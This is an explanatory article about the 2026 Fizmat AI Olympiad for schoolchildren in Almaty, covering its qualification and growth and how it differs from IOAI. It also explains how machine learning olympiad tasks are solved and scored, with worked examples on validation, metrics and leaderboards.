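# FAIO 2026, the international school olympiad in artificial intelligence in Almaty

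## What the olympiad is and what happened in Almaty in October 2026

The Fizmat AI Olympiad (FAIO) is a team contest in artificial intelligence for schoolchildren. The Republican Physics and Mathematics School (RFMSH) in Almaty, Kazakhstan's largest city, has run it every autumn since 2024. RFMSH is a selective school founded by the state. "Fizmat" is Russian shorthand for physics and mathematics, and in the olympiad's name it refers to the school. School teams compete in a qualifying round, and the best go on to a final in Almaty.

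The third final ran from 26 to 30 October 2026 and drew 49 teams from 15 countries, according to *Новосибирская школьница завоевала бронзу на международной олимпиаде по ИИ* (2026), an article in Новосибирские новости ("Novosibirsk News"), a municipal news site in Siberia. One team came from Lyceum 22 in Novosibirsk, and Varvara Gnedykh, a tenth-grader there, won a bronze medal. The article does not name any gold or silver medallists or include a daily programme or prize sums.

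The 2026 final lasted five days, compared with one day for the first final in 2024 and two for the second. Some of the extra time may have gone to arrivals and ceremonies rather than more competition.

### What a bronze medal means here

A school subject olympiad is a competition in which pupils solve problems well beyond the ordinary curriculum in one subject, such as mathematics or physics. The format is old and popular across the former Soviet Union. Many entrants can win the same colour of medal, unlike in sport, where each colour usually goes to one athlete or team. A bronze therefore shows that a pupil scored within a good range, not that they came third.

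Almaty already hosts the well-established International Zhautykov Olympiad, an annual contest in mathematics, physics and computer science. Kyrgyzstan's team won two gold, three silver and six bronze medals at the January 2026 olympiad (Сизов, 2026).

FAIO seems to work in the same way. Two teams from a single school in Aktobe won bronze in 2025, according to *Bronze Medalists of the International Artificial Intelligence Olympiad* (2025) by Nazarbayev Intellectual Schools, a network of selective state schools in Kazakhstan. An Armenian team also won bronze that year, Alpha News reported in *Armenian students win bronze at International AI Olympiad* (2025), which makes at least three bronze teams in a final of roughly fifty. Gnedykh was therefore probably one of several bronze winners in 2026, though the number that year is unknown.

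The bronze also probably belongs to a Novosibirsk team rather than to her alone. Новосибирские новости credited it to her by name but mentioned that she had competed alongside classmates. In 2025, all three bronze teams had three members and the medal went to the team, though the organisers may have changed the rules for 2026.

Prizes at FAIO can include money. A team from Petropavlovsk, in northern Kazakhstan, took third place in 2025 and received a certificate for 100,000 tenge, according to Nazarbayev Intellectual Schools in *Students of the Nazarbayev Intellectual School in Petropavlovsk have once again proved* (2025). That is about $215 at the exchange rate The Times of Central Asia displayed in August 2026.

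### The school that runs it

RFMSH had experience hosting school competitions before it took up artificial intelligence. It was the base for the nineteenth Zhautykov Olympiad, for which El.kz, a Kazakh news site, announced more than 1,200 pupils in 281 teams from 25 countries. FAIO is still small by comparison. In April 2026 RFMSH also hosted a two-day physics contest, described in the Republican Physics and Mathematics School's *Open Kazakhstan Young Physicists’ Tournament* (2026).

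The school appears under several abbreviations in English. It used RFMS in its own letter about the physics tournament, and the Nazarbayev schools have used both RFMSH and RFMM (from the Kazakh name).

FAIO began as a national competition for pupils in grades 8 to 11 "who are just beginning to explore" the field, according to *Fizmat AI Olympiad* (Nazarbayev Intellectual Schools, 2024). Some entrants may no longer be beginners. Four of the six bronze medallists from Aktobe in 2025 were in grade 12, and some teams come from schools that have taught the subject for years. Gnedykh's lyceum, for example, opened an artificial intelligence laboratory in 2022, where pupils study programming, data analysis and machine learning and prepare for olympiads.

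### What the teams have to know

For the 2025 edition, Nazarbayev Intellectual Schools said the olympiad aims to develop skills in programming, mathematics, data analysis, machine learning and project work.

Machine learning means building a program that learns a rule from examples, instead of writing the rule by hand. To predict what a flat will sell for, a programmer could write a rule such as a fixed amount per square metre plus a supplement for a central district. With machine learning, the programmer supplies several thousand past sales, each with its floor area, district, year of construction and price. The program then adjusts the numbers in a formula until the results are close to the known prices. The formula with its adjusted numbers is the model, and it can predict a price for a flat that was not among the examples.

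Data analysis means finding out what a set of data contains and whether it is reliable. A pupil might find that two hundred of the flats have a floor area of zero, that some prices are in dollars and others in tenge, or that nearly all the sales come from one district. A model trained on uncorrected data will learn the errors along with the pattern. Plotting the data and checking the averages can also show which details affect the price and which the pupil can drop.

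Both kinds of work also use the other skills in the list. The pupil needs programming to load the data, repair it and run the training, and mathematics to understand what the training adjusts and why a result is poor. Project work is harder to define, since the term could cover anything from a prototype to a presentation before a jury.

### A different contest from IOAI

FAIO is easy to confuse with the International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence (IOAI), and journalists and schools have added to the confusion. Alpha News, relaying Armenia's education ministry, called FAIO 2025 the "2nd International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence", a name that fits IOAI's second edition, held in Beijing a few months earlier. The headline from the Aktobe school used nearly the same name. The problem is worse in Russian, because the ordinary words for "an international olympiad in artificial intelligence"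 are also IOAI's title, and Новосибирские новости used them for FAIO in 2026.

FAIO and IOAI are also easy to confuse because both began in 2024 and held their third editions in Kazakhstan in 2026. IOAI met in Astana, the capital, from 2 to 8 August, nearly three months before the FAIO final in Almaty.

FAIO and IOAI have different organisers. IOAI's page *Republic of Kazakhstan* names the main host for 2026 as the Competitive Programming Federation of Kazakhstan, a public association that promotes programming contests across the country. IOAI moves to a new host country each year, whereas FAIO belongs to one school and has stayed in that school's city.

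The entrants also differ, and this matters more for judging a result. Countries send national teams to IOAI, and more than 120 teams from 103 countries and territories registered for Astana (DKNews.kz, *500 Young AI Talents from 103 Countries Gather in Astana*, 2026). Medals go to individual students, and all eight members of Kazakhstan's team won one (DKNews.kz, *Kazakhstan Wins Eight Medals at IOAI 2026, Ranks 6th Overall*, 2026).

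At FAIO a school can enter several teams, and the organisers choose the finalists from the results of the qualifying round. Armenia's four teams in 2025 all came from Photon College in Gyumri. Their bronze was a good result for the college, but it doesn't show much about how Armenia's strongest young programmers would have done, since there was no national selection. Novosibirsk's bronze in 2026 is likewise evidence about the lyceum that won it, which has its own AI laboratory, and not about schoolchildren across the region. The region's digital minister, Sergei Tsukar, nevertheless took it as confirmation of the high level of digital skills among local schoolchildren.

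## How teams qualify and how the contest grew from 2024 to 2026

The detailed rules for advancing from the qualifying round to the Almaty final are hard to establish. Most of the evidence comes from schools and ministries announcing their own pupils' medals, and they had little reason to explain the selection process.

### Who can enter

The 2024 contest was limited to grades 8 to 11, roughly ages 13 to 17. The Aktobe medallists in 2025 included twelfth-graders, so the limit had either changed or never been strict. Most schools in Kazakhstan end after grade 11, but the Nazarbayev schools have a grade 12, so "grades 8 to 11" may have been a loose way of saying "up to the end of school".

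Pupils of different ages can compete on the same team. One of the two Aktobe teams had a member from each of grades 10, 11 and 12, according to Nazarbayev Intellectual Schools. There is no sign that FAIO ranks younger teams separately. APhB, a team physics tournament in Kazakhstan, has a junior league for grades 8 and 9 and a senior league for grades 10 to 12, according to its website. Age matters because training a machine learning model often relies on derivatives, which schools teach in the upper grades. An eighth-grader at FAIO may have to learn them independently to understand the training methods.

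Teams normally seem to have three members. The 2025 bronze teams did, and the Nazarbayev school in Astana sent six pupils in two teams in 2024. But some teams were smaller. Alpha News reported 124 students in 47 teams in 2025, an average of 2.6 per team and 17 fewer students than 47 full teams would have had. If the organisers accepted pairs but not single entrants, 30 teams had three members and 17 had two. A few of the missing members may have been pupils who fell ill or couldn't travel.

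A school can send at least four teams, as Photon College in Gyumri did in 2025. This favours schools with a large AI club, which get several chances at a medal. A school also doesn't have to choose its three best pupils before the contest.

### The qualifying round

According to Nazarbayev Intellectual Schools, the 2024 qualifying round took place online on 10 November and the final at RFMSH on 24 November. Two weeks is enough time to arrange a trip within Kazakhstan, even from Astana, nearly 1,000 kilometres from Almaty, but very little for a school abroad, which may need plane tickets, parental consent forms and sometimes visas.

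The 2025 timetable was easier for foreign teams because it left at least four weeks between the first stage in September and the final on 30 and 31 October. The organisers may have started earlier because they expected teams from abroad, or because a larger entry would take longer to mark.

Alpha News described the 2025 qualifying round as online, but the Aktobe school wrote that its pupils had passed the "first offline qualifying round" before going on to an "offline final". One of them may be mistaken, and the school could easily have repeated the word "offline" by accident. They could also both be right. Pupils in Aktobe may have sat the round together in a supervised classroom while the Gyumri teams took it over the internet, or everyone may have received the tasks online and the school called the round "offline" because its pupils were in one room. The difference affects how far the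 results can be trusted, since teachers can supervise a classroom much more easily than pupils working at home.

It is unclear what tasks the qualifying round contains or how long teams have to solve them. One possible format is that of APhB, another contest for pupils in Kazakhstan, which used a single team round in 2024. Teams registered by 1 May and could start at any time between 12 and 19 May, but had to finish within five hours of starting. A long window helps schools with different timetables and time zones, but a team starting on the last day could have heard about the problems from a team that started on the first.

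PROD, an international olympiad in software development, has a longer qualifying process. Its 2025–26 edition began with an online test in mathematics and basic programming, according to El.kz's *PROD Olympiad opens its doors to students from Kazakhstan* (2025). Those who passed spent up to eleven days in January on a practical task, such as building part of a mobile app, and the best advanced to a two-round final. Prize-winners from earlier years could skip the test and start at the practical stage.

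A short test is easy to run and mark, but it is a poor measure of whether a pupil can build something that works. A practical task measures this better, although it takes longer and gives entrants more opportunity to get outside help. FAIO appears to have only one round before the final, so the organisers have to rely on its result. There is no evidence that earlier FAIO medallists get a place automatically.

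### How the organisers choose the finalists

The exact rule for choosing finalists from the qualifying results is unknown. The organisers could invite a fixed number of top-ranked teams, or every team above a certain score. They could also reserve places for each country, in which case a team from a new country might qualify ahead of a stronger one from Kazakhstan.

The four Gyumri teams are some evidence against tight quotas, since any limit per school or per country must have been at least four. The simplest explanation is that teams were ranked by score alone, but a quota of four or more is also possible.

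The Gyumri and Aktobe schools also had different results in the final. Of Photon College's four teams, only the one it called its first team, whose members were all in grade 11, won a medal. Two Aktobe teams, each with its own supervising teacher, won bronze. These cases can't show how likely a finalist is to win a medal, because schools that don't win one rarely publish an article about it.

It is also unclear who pays for travel. Sending four teams of three from Armenia to Almaty would mean paying for flights and accommodation for twelve pupils and at least one teacher. The 100,000 tenge that the Petropavlovsk team received for third place in 2025 would cover only a small part of that. If schools or parents have to pay, some teams that qualify will probably stay at home because they can't afford the trip. If RFMSH or a sponsor pays, the budget limits how many teams the organisers can invite.

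### The three editions in figures

The table gives the main figures for each year. The numbers of teams, students and countries are for the final, although for 2025 this is an inference.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualifying round | 10 November, online | September, accounts differ on format | About 1,500 entrants from 28 countries reported |
| Final | 24 November | 30–31 October | 26–30 October |
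| Teams | Unknown | 47 | 49 |
| Students | Unknown | 124 | Unknown, at most 147 in teams of three |
| Countries | Unknown | 7 | 15 |

The first edition, in 2024, was a national competition, so it was probably small and mostly or entirely Kazakh. The Astana school's two teams won a gold and a bronze. The second edition, in 2025, had teams from seven countries. The number of teams in 2024 is unknown, so the increase in size can't be calculated.

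The 2026 figure of about 1,500 entrants has no clear source and deserves more caution than the numbers for the final. It could include pupils who registered but never submitted a solution, since online contests often lose many entrants between registration and the first task.

### Did the contest grow twelvefold?

In 2026, 1,500 people entered FAIO's qualifying round. The figure of 124 students for 2025 probably covers only those who reached the final, so the contest almost certainly did not grow twelvefold in a year, as comparing the two numbers would suggest.

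The 124 were probably finalists, although Alpha News did not say so outright. It gave the dates of the final, 30 and 31 October, as the dates of the olympiad, and treated the September stage as the qualifying round. The number of teams, 47, is also very close to the 49 that came to Almaty in 2026. If 47 teams had been the whole entry in 2025, either the final would have had far fewer teams or the qualifying round would have eliminated hardly anyone.

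Entries grew at most twelvefold from 2025 to 2026, since all 124 finalists in 2025 must first have entered the qualifying round. Entries would have tripled if 500 pupils entered in 2025, and risen by half if 1,000 did. Only the organisers' entry figures for 2025 could show the actual increase.

The same problem comes up in other contests. The 2026 Northern Eurasia olympiad in artificial intelligence had 164 candidates from 17 countries in its preliminary stage, and 60 pupils attended a later training camp, according to Artificial Intelligence Alliance's *The Russian National Team for the International AI Olympiad* (2026). The 60 pupils came from 23 Russian cities, so the camp may never have been open to most of the candidates, and 37% (60 of 164) may not be the share who qualified.

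IOAI has a more useful growth figure because it compares one final with another. The 2026 final had 465 students from 105 countries, 64% more than the year before, according to Алексей Тетерин's *Третий год подряд. Школьная сборная России стала чемпионом олимпиады по ИИ* (2026), an article on the Russian news site aif.ru. The 64% could refer to students or to countries. If it refers to students, about 284 took part in 2025.

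By the same comparison, FAIO's final grew much less, from 47 teams in 2025 to 49 in 2026, or about 4%. The number of countries more than doubled, from 7 to 15, so the average number of teams per country fell from nearly seven to just over three.

The most likely explanation is that the organisers have room for about fifty teams. A final needs computers, supervisors and accommodation for visitors, which one school can't easily double in a year. When more countries compete for the same number of places, the places become harder to win. If the figure of 1,500 entrants is right and teams had at most three members, no more than about one entrant in ten reached the 2026 final. The number of entrants for 2025 is missing, so it is unclear whether qualifying was harder in 2026.

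### How international the final is

Another figure, that teams from "up to 16 countries" would take part in the 2026 final, has no clear source. The wording suggests a plan made before the event, since someone counting the teams afterwards would not need "up to". Новосибирские новости later put the number at 15. One country's team may have qualified and then failed to come, or the organisers may have been allowing for late changes.

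Small differences like this are common. When IOAI opened in Astana, DKNews.kz reported registered teams from 103 countries and territories. The aif.ru article gave 105 countries a few days later, and TÜBİTAK's *A Proud Achievement At The 3rd International Olympiad In Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave 108 countries and 473 students. TÜBİTAK is the Turkish state research council, which supports Turkey's olympiad teams. Late arrivals, or different ways of counting territories and countries that sent two teams, could explain some of the gap. The FAIO final became much more international whether the correct figure is 15 or 16.

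If 28 countries did enter the qualifying round, 13 of them had no team in the final. Their teams may have scored too low, or the trip may have been too expensive. The 28 could also include countries where only one or two pupils signed up.

The share of finalist teams from Kazakhstan is unknown, but it was at most 71% in 2026 and 81% in 2025. In 2026, fourteen other countries had at least one team each, leaving at most 35 of the 49 places for Kazakhstan. In 2025, Armenia had four teams and five other countries had at least one each, leaving at most 38 of the 47. The real shares may have been well below these limits, but Kazakh teams were probably the largest group in both years, since they had the shortest journey and the contest had started as a national one.

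Almaty's older Zhautykov Olympiad had more than 600 pupils from 16 countries in January 2026, including Armenia, Bulgaria, Mongolia and Pakistan, Сизов reported. With teams of at most three, FAIO's final that October had less than a quarter as many pupils, from almost as many countries. RFMSH's earlier work as a base for Zhautykov may have helped, since it would have given RFMSH contacts at strong schools across the region.

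## How a machine learning task is solved and scored

FAIO's tasks and scoring rules are hard to find. Nazarbayev Intellectual Schools described the 2024 tasks only in general terms, as a way to develop creative thinking and logic. *awesome ioai tasks*, a public collection of problems from AI olympiads in many countries, does not mention FAIO in any task description. The organisers may still share past tasks with entrants.

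The collection covers the contest used to select Kazakhstan's IOAI team. Over four days, pupils restored images that a filter had altered, grouped football players by their statistics, sorted code into easy, medium and hard, and worked out where in a sentence a hidden word belonged. Kazakh pupils preparing for FAIO may well practise on these tasks, but there is no evidence that FAIO sets similar ones.

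IOAI is more open than FAIO and published all six individual tasks from its 2025 contest in Beijing, along with the data and reference solutions. One task, about forged paintings, is simple enough to follow from the statement to the solution. FAIO's tasks may be easier or of a different kind.

### How it differs from other olympiad tasks

In an ordinary programming task, the pupil writes a program that computes an exact answer, such as the length of the shortest route between two towns on a road map. The judges then run the program on maps the pupil hasn't seen. Under IOI's *Contest Rules* for the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics, the main world programming contest for schools, each test case earns its own score, and the program must stay within time and memory limits. Running parts of the program in parallel doesn't get around the time limit, because the judges add up the running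 time of all the parts. A pupil can often prove on paper that a method is correct before submitting it.

A solution to a machine learning task can rarely be proved correct. Nobody can write an exact rule for recognising a chicken in a photograph, so the pupil's program makes predictions, and some of them are wrong. The score depends on how many are wrong or how far off they are. A program usually gets full marks if it does about as well as the best known solution, which may still make mistakes.

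In a data analysis task, pupils answer questions about data they already have. With the flat sales described earlier, they might have to find the district where prices rose fastest. They don't have to predict prices for unseen flats, and a marker can check the answer against the same table. Even with clean data, pupils can easily draw a hasty conclusion. For example, prices in a district can seem to rise only because more large flats sold there that year.

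Machine learning contests also tend to give pupils more time. In Beijing, IOAI (2025) allowed six hours for a set of three tasks, while the *Contest Rules* for the 2026 European Junior Olympiad in Informatics (EJOI) allow four hours for three. EJOI is for younger pupils and sets different tasks, but pupils probably spend some of IOAI's extra time waiting for models to train.

IOAI tries to keep those waits short. Its *Call For Tasks* for 2027 asks for tasks that run in under ten minutes on a T4, a modest graphics processor. At ten minutes a run, a pupil could fit 36 runs into six hours, or 12 for each of three tasks.

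### The painting task

The task gave contestants a set of points, each describing a real or fake painting with five numbers, according to *IOAI 2025 Day 2* (2025) in An IOAI solution repository, an unofficial collection of write-ups. The task statement specified that real and fake paintings formed separate clusters, so a fake would usually lie near other fakes. Only a very small number of points in the training data were labelled "real" or "fake", and contestants had to label every point in the test data.

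The pupil doesn't need to know anything about art. The five numbers could be measurements of pigment or canvas, or they could be made up.

### Reading the data

A pupil can't draw a graph with five axes, so many of the strongest contestants first reduced the five numbers to two, mostly with one of two standard methods. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the points spread out most and plots the points along the top two. t-SNE arranges the points on a flat map so that close neighbours stay close, but it can distort longer distances.

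With PCA, the paintings formed two half-moon shapes, and t-SNE pulled the two groups further apart. Even plotting only the first two of the five numbers separated them fairly well.

Pupils who skip this step can lose hours. In this task, a pupil who started training at once on the few labelled paintings would have ignored the unlabelled ones. The unlabelled points held most of the useful information, because the shape they form shows where one group ends and the other begins.

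Misreading the statement hurts a contestant's score just as much, and help is limited. In Beijing, contestants could ask IOAI's scientific committee only yes-or-no questions, and the committee could also reply by referring them to the relevant part of the statement.

### Holding part of the data back

Before training a model, the pupil normally sets aside some of the labelled examples, perhaps a fifth. The pupil trains the model on the rest, then checks its predictions on the examples set aside.

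This is necessary because a model can score perfectly on its own training examples without having learned anything useful. One simple method, K-nearest neighbours, gives each point the label most common among the K labelled points closest to it. If K is 1 and the pupil tests the method on its training data, the closest labelled point to each painting is the painting itself. The method is therefore always right, but its score doesn't show how well it would label new paintings.

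Holding back data to check a model is a problem when there are few labels. If a pupil had ten labelled paintings and set aside two, the model would lose a fifth of its examples, and the score on those two could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A plot of the clusters is then probably a better guide than a held-back score.

The most common way to spoil the check is leakage, where information about the held-back or test examples gets into the training. Suppose a farm camera takes a photo every few seconds and the pupil splits the photos at random. The held-back set will then contain photos nearly identical to ones in the training set. The model can recognise these, so its score will be too high. Keeping all the photos from each day in the same set avoids this.

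Leakage can also come from a column in a table. A model that predicts whether a customer will cancel a subscription will look excellent if the data include the date of the final bill, but nobody has that date when the prediction is needed.

Contests differ in how much a solution may use the test data. PAN's *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2025*, a research contest in recognising text written by AI, required systems to judge each test case without using the others. The best painting solutions would have broken this rule, because they used the way the test points clustered together. They earned almost full marks at IOAI, which was reasonable because the contestants used only the positions of the test points and not their labels. However, a method that needs a whole batch of paintings is of little use to a museum that wants to check a single one.

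### Building a baseline

A baseline is a simple solution whose score is the lower reference point for a task. For the paintings, it could be K-nearest neighbours trained on the few labels as given. It takes minutes to write and tests whether the data load properly and the judging system accepts the file of predictions, so a pupil can find a formatting error in the first half hour and still have time to fix it.

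It also gives the pupil a score to beat. Without one, a pupil can spend three hours on a complicated model and never notice that a five-line program would score higher.

IOAI usually provides a baseline in the task statement, so contestants start with a working program. In its call for 2027 tasks, IOAI also asks for a baseline, along with code for loading the data and calculating the score. But a pupil may spend the whole contest adjusting the supplied program when a different approach would work better. In the painting task, the contestants with 99 points didn't train on the labels.

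### Choosing and training a model

Contestants from Brazil and Hungary earned 97 points with K-nearest neighbours. They reduced the data to two dimensions, as described above, but there were so few labels that the method put some points in the wrong cluster. A point at the tip of one half moon could easily be closer to a labelled painting in the other. To fix this, the contestants looked at the plot, labelled by hand more points whose cluster was clear, and changed K until the method separated the two clusters correctly.

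Contestants from Australia and Greece did slightly better with DBSCAN, a method that finds clusters without labels. It joins points that lie within a set distance of each other, then joins their neighbours, and stops when the next gap is too wide. They ran it on the t-SNE map with a distance of 4 and a minimum group size of 2, and scored 99.36 points. Brazil's contestants noticed that one cluster on their t-SNE map lay above the horizontal axis and the other below it, so an even shorter solution, checking whether the vertical coordinate was positive, was enough for nearly full marks.

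This task was flawed by IOAI's own standards. In its call for 2027, IOAI asks for problems that resist "hammers", general-purpose methods that work without much thought, but two standard tools used in sequence solved this one almost completely. Contestants still had to realise that the labels mattered less than the shape of the data, which takes some insight under time pressure.

Other tasks need a model with far more adjustable values. In IOAI's chicken-counting task, contestants had to count the chickens in each farm photo. The training data included a density map for each photo, a grid of small numbers that added up to the true count. According to *IOAI 2025 Day 1* (2025), from the same repository, a solution from Australia earned 88 points with a neural network, a model built from many layers of simple calculations.

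The Australian solution reused ResNet50, a network already trained to recognise objects in ordinary photographs. It removed the last two layers, which seemed to be mainly for naming objects, and froze the rest so that training would not change them. It then attached a U-Net, a type of network that outputs an image, and trained the combination to draw density maps.

Reusing a network saves time and makes overfitting less likely. A model overfits when it matches the quirks of particular examples so closely that its results on new ones get worse. A large network can memorise that the photo with a red bucket has 43 chickens, which doesn't help it count the chickens in another barn. If most of its numbers are frozen during training, the network can memorise less. The usual sign of overfitting is that the error on the training data keeps falling while the error on the held-back data starts to rise.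 The pupil should stop training at about that point or use a simpler model.

The Australian solution replaced the baseline's pretrained network with ResNet50 and also added the U-Net, so we can't tell from its 88 points whether ResNet50 was the best choice. A fair test would change one part at a time, which contestants seldom have time to do.

Pupils can also run out of time. In 2025, IOAI gave no extra time to finish training after the contest ended, so a pupil who started a long run too late could be left with nothing to submit.

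### Examining the errors

An average score doesn't show which examples a model gets wrong, so the pupil has to check the worst predictions and look for what they have in common. The model may, for example, count too few chickens in dark photos, or too many where there are white sacks on the floor.

The Australian model sometimes predicted a negative number of chickens. Nothing in its training ruled this out, because the network processes a density map only as a grid of numbers. Adding a final step called ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero, solved the problem. A pupil who looked only at the average error might never have noticed it.

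This step can also cause overfitting through the pupil's own corrections. After twenty rounds of checking the model on the held-back photos and correcting its mistakes, the pupil has fitted the solution to those photos, so the score on them is too high. It helps to keep a second held-back set and check it only once or twice.

### Submitting the predictions

IOAI contestants in 2025 submitted code, a trained model, a file of predictions or a combination of these, depending on the task. Good solutions can fail at submission for reasons that have little to do with machine learning.

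The DBSCAN solution to the painting task could have failed on the final data because of how the algorithm numbers clusters. It numbers them in the order it finds them, so the cluster containing the first point in the file becomes cluster 0, whether its paintings are real or fake. If the first painting was real in the trial data but fake in the final data, the same code would swap every label, and a score of 0.998 would become about 0.002.

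The Greek contestants chose two submissions for the final judging, one that had scored 0.998 in the trial and the same one with its labels swapped, which had scored 0.002, so one of them was bound to be right. Sorting the points by their vertical coordinate before running DBSCAN would have been neater, because the upper cluster would then always come first.

Running time can also be a problem. In the contest's Pixel Efficiency task, contestants had to crop each wildlife photo to a small rectangle in which a given AI model could still recognise the animal. The rectangle could cover at most 6.25% of the photo, or 56 by 56 pixels in a photo of 224 by 224. According to an IOAI solution repository, the test set had 700 photos and the time limit was eight minutes. That leaves about 0.7 seconds per photo, far too little to try every possible rectangle.

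### How a metric turns predictions into a number

A metric is the formula that turns a model's predictions into a score. The choice of metric matters because the same model can score very well on one and very poorly on another.

Take a filter that has to find spam among 1,000 messages, of which 100 are spam. There are four possible outcomes for each message. A true positive (TP) is a spam message that the filter flags, and a false positive (FP) is an ordinary message that it flags by mistake. A false negative (FN) is a spam message that it misses, and a true negative (TN) is an ordinary message that it correctly leaves alone. The most common metrics combine the counts of these outcomes:

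Accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN)

Precision = TP / (TP + FP)

Recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Accuracy is the share of all messages that the filter gets right. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are spam, and recall is the share of all spam that the filter flags. F1 combines precision and recall into one number.

The table compares a filter that flags nothing with one that flags 120 messages, 80 of them spam.

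| | Flags nothing | Flags 120 messages |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 0 | 80 |
| False positives | 0 | 40 |
| False negatives | 100 | 20 |
| True negatives | 900 | 860 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 94% |
| Precision | Undefined (0/0) | 0.67 |
| Recall | 0 | 0.80 |
| F1 | 0 by convention | 0.73 |

The two filters differ by only four points in accuracy, although one of them finds no spam at all. F1 shows the difference clearly. It also gives a low score to a filter that flags all 1,000 messages, which has perfect recall but a precision of only 0.10. The ordinary average of precision and recall would be 0.55, but F1 is 0.18 because it stays close to the lower number.

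The same gap appears in real contests. On one leaderboard at AIcrowd, a platform for data science competitions, the top entry had an accuracy of 0.988 but an F1 of only 0.558, most likely because most of its correct answers were easy negatives, like the 900 ordinary messages. The entry's precision was 0.621 and its recall 0.578, which would give an F1 of about 0.60 by the formula above. The organisers probably calculated F1 for each category and averaged the scores, which generally gives a different result. A pupil should therefore check how a task calculates its metric, even when the name is familiar.

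The metric in the painting task was probably accuracy or something similar. Swapping every label turns an accuracy of 99.8% into 0.2%, which matches the scores of 0.998 and 0.002.

Tasks that ask for a number need a different kind of metric, since a prediction of 49 chickens is much better than a prediction of 10 when the true count is 50. A common choice is root mean squared error (RMSE). For n predictions p₁ to pₙ and true values t₁ to tₙ, the formula is:

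RMSE = √( ((p₁ − t₁)² + … + (pₙ − tₙ)²) / n )

Suppose a model's counts for four photos are off by 2, −3, 0 and −12 chickens. The squares of these errors are 4, 9, 0 and 144, which average 39.25. The square root of that average, the RMSE, is about 6.3. The average error, ignoring the signs, is 4.25. RMSE is higher because squaring gives large errors more weight, so a pupil scored by this metric should first deal with the photo that is off by 12.

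A metric can also reward caution. PAN encouraged entrants to answer 0.5, meaning "undecided", rather than make a wrong prediction, and one of its metrics gave partial credit for undecided cases. Plain accuracy gives no credit for an undecided answer, so guessing is never worse.

### From metric to points

An F1 of 0.73 could be an excellent result on a hard task and a poor one on an easy task. To add up results from several tasks, organisers have to convert each metric to a common scale. A simple way is to give 0 points for the baseline and 100 for a strong reference solution:

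Points = 100 × (score − baseline) / (reference − baseline)

Suppose the spam task has a baseline F1 of 0.50 and a reference F1 of 0.90. The filter with an F1 of 0.73 would then score about 57 points. These numbers are invented.

IOAI's 2025 rules used the same formula, with the baseline solution's score at the bottom of the scale. The top was either 90% of the score of the scientific committee's near-optimal solution or the best contestant's score, whichever was higher. In IOAI's worked example, the baseline has an accuracy of 60%, the committee's solution 95% and the best contestant 90%. Since 90% of 95 is 85.5, the best contestant's score is the top of the scale. A contestant with an accuracy of 85% gets 100 × 25/30, or 83.33 points.

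A pupil's points therefore depend partly on how well the best contestant does. If the best contestant in that example had reached 95%, the pupil with 85% would have earned only 71 points. If nobody had done better than 85%, the committee's solution would have set the top at 85.5%, and the pupil would have earned 98. The method gives a brilliant solution full credit even when it beats the committee's, but has the disadvantage that such a solution lowers the points of everyone below it on that task.

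When the baseline is high, the 90% rule can put the committee's figure below it. With a baseline of 90% and a committee solution of 95%, the committee's figure drops to 85.5%, so the best contestant's result alone sets the top of the scale. The rule also only makes sense for metrics where higher is better. For RMSE, "whichever is higher" would pick the worse result, so a task that measures error has to convert it into a score first.

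Partial credit helps separate teams that would otherwise tie. At the final of AI-olympiaden (2025), another AI olympiad, each of the five tasks was worth 100 points, and the winning team scored 422.55 overall. All of the top six teams got full marks on one task. On the hardest task, the winners got 44.47 points and two of the other five teams got none. If only perfect solutions had counted, the winners would have had credit for two tasks, and the next five teams would have tied with one each.

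IOAI issued new *Contest Rules* for 2026, covering the same three contests as in 2025: the individual contest, a team challenge and GAITE, a simplified version of the individual contest with hints. The scoring details may have changed, but in the separate 2026 track for AI systems, IOAI still scored each system relative to the best AI score on the task (IOAI, 2026).

### Public and private leaderboards

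A leaderboard ranks submissions. Many contests have two, each using a different part of the test data. The public leaderboard is visible during the contest, and the private one decides the result.

Benin's national AI olympiad, for which 404 people signed up in 2026, worked this way in its first phase. According to Zindi's *Benin National Olympiad for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the organisers' benchmark solution scored 0.898 on the public leaderboard and 0.914 on the private one. The solution was the same both times, so the 0.016 difference came from the choice of test examples. Two contestants whose public scores differ by 0.01 may therefore be equally good.

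IOAI used a stricter version in 2025. During the contest, contestants saw their own scores on "Leaderboard A", which used validation data, but the final scores came from separate test data. They also saw the baseline's score and the best score so far, so they could judge how much room for improvement a task had and whether to continue with it. They could not see the other contestants' scores or ranks, though people outside the hall could follow the full ranking live.

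The reason for keeping some test data private is that a pupil can overfit to a leaderboard just by submitting often. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and the public test has 100 items. By luck, it will sometimes get 76 right and sometimes 84. The standard error, which measures the typical size of this variation, is:

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 points

Suppose the pupil submits 20 different models, each right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 87% on average. The pupil will probably choose that model and believe it is seven points better than it is. On the private leaderboard, it will score around 80%.

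More submissions inflate the best score further. With 50, the limit per task in IOAI's 2026 track for AI systems, the best would score about 89%. A larger test set reduces this effect. With 1,000 items, the standard error falls to about 1.3 points, and the best of 20 submissions would score a little over 82%.

The effect is usually smaller in practice because the errors of different submissions are not independent. A pupil's twentieth submission is often the nineteenth with one setting changed, so both fail on mostly the same examples. But the effect doesn't disappear, and the best protection is for pupils to rely mainly on their own held-back set and use the leaderboard as a second check.

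Making many submissions doesn't guarantee a good result. On one task at AI-olympiaden, the fourth-placed team made 48 submissions and scored 48.34, while the winners made 5 and scored 78.81. Over all five tasks, the winners made 16 submissions and the fourth-placed team made 100. Strong teams may need fewer submissions, so these numbers can't show that submitting often does harm.

### Who gets a medal at IOAI

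Only the individual contest counted towards medals at IOAI in 2025. Each task was worth up to 100 points, and a contestant's total over the two days decided the medal. IOAI set the gold cutoff at the highest score that would give gold to at least one-twelfth of the contestants. At least a quarter had to receive gold or silver, and at least half had to receive a medal. Contestants with the same score got the same medal, so the actual shares could be slightly higher.

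A contestant without a medal could get an honourable mention by finishing in roughly the top half on one of the two days. The three highest scorers also received trophies. Team leaders could appeal against a result, but a review could lower a score as well as raise it.

If all 473 students whom TÜBİTAK counted in Astana in 2026 competed for medals, and medals were awarded in the same proportions as in 2025, at least 40 students won gold, at least 119 won gold or silver, and at least 237 won a medal of any kind. A team of eight average contestants would then win about four medals on average. Kazakhstan's team of eight won eight medals, which is a strong result.

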